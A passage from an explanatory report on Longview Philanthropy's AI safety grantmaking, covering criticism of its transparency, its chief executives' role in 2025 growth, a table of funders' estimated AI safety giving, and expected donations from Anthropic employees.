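Longview does not seem to have answered him directly, but its published process partly addresses his point. Longview gives donors a written case for each grant, the best case against it, and numerical predictions they can check later. Giving What We Can also saw some of Longview's private reasoning in 2023 and rated the Emerging Challenges Fund among its top funds. The rating is useful evidence, but Giving What We Can had helped create the fund, and most of Longview's current AI grantmakers joined after the evaluation.

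Habryka's complaint about safe, legible grants fits the public fund best, since Longview set it up to support "effective, legible work". The private funds exist partly to take bigger risks, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do, because only donors get the reports. Longview's shift of money into private channels may therefore weaken his point about cautious grants while strengthening the one about transparency.

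### How much of the growth is due to Dhaliwal

Dhaliwal was chief executive while the money doubled in 2025, and she took some of the donor calls herself. The best evidence for her strategy is that Hearsum attributes part of that year's increase to Longview's work with donors who already accepted the risks. Longview created the $100,000 offer for such donors in Dhaliwal's first months as sole chief executive, or not long after. It had launched the Frontier AI Fund slightly earlier, in December 2024, when she may have been co-chief executive.

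The operating grant of almost $16 million that Open Philanthropy made in October 2024 did much to make the new hires possible. At the US pay Longview advertised in mid-2025, six more grantmakers would cost between $0.7 million and $1.1 million a year, so Longview could afford them whoever was in charge, though its leaders still had to decide whom to hire.

Giving to AI safety was also growing almost everywhere. The *AI safety funder bulletin* has these rough estimates for some of the larger funders:

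| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 2.5 times |
| Longview | $60 million | $350 million | 5.8 times |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 3.3 times |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 0.9 times |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 times |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | — |

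Longview's 2025 figure includes nuclear grants and its 2026 figure probably doesn't, so its AI giving may have grown even faster than the table shows. If Longview had only kept pace with Coefficient Giving, it would have reached $150 million, so the other $200 million needs an explanation specific to Longview.

Employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the most likely source. Chen had the impression that those who could already sell shares planned to give mostly through Longview, which puzzled him. More money may follow Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, though not that they will give it through Longview.

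Neither Dhaliwal nor Cargill made Anthropic's shares valuable. But Anthropic's employees could have gone to other advisers, and Longview had staff in the Bay Area and a service for people who already worried about AI before most of the money arrived. Both women can fairly take some credit for that preparation, as Cargill was still president and advising donors throughout 2025. Longview does not publish which of them brought in which donors.
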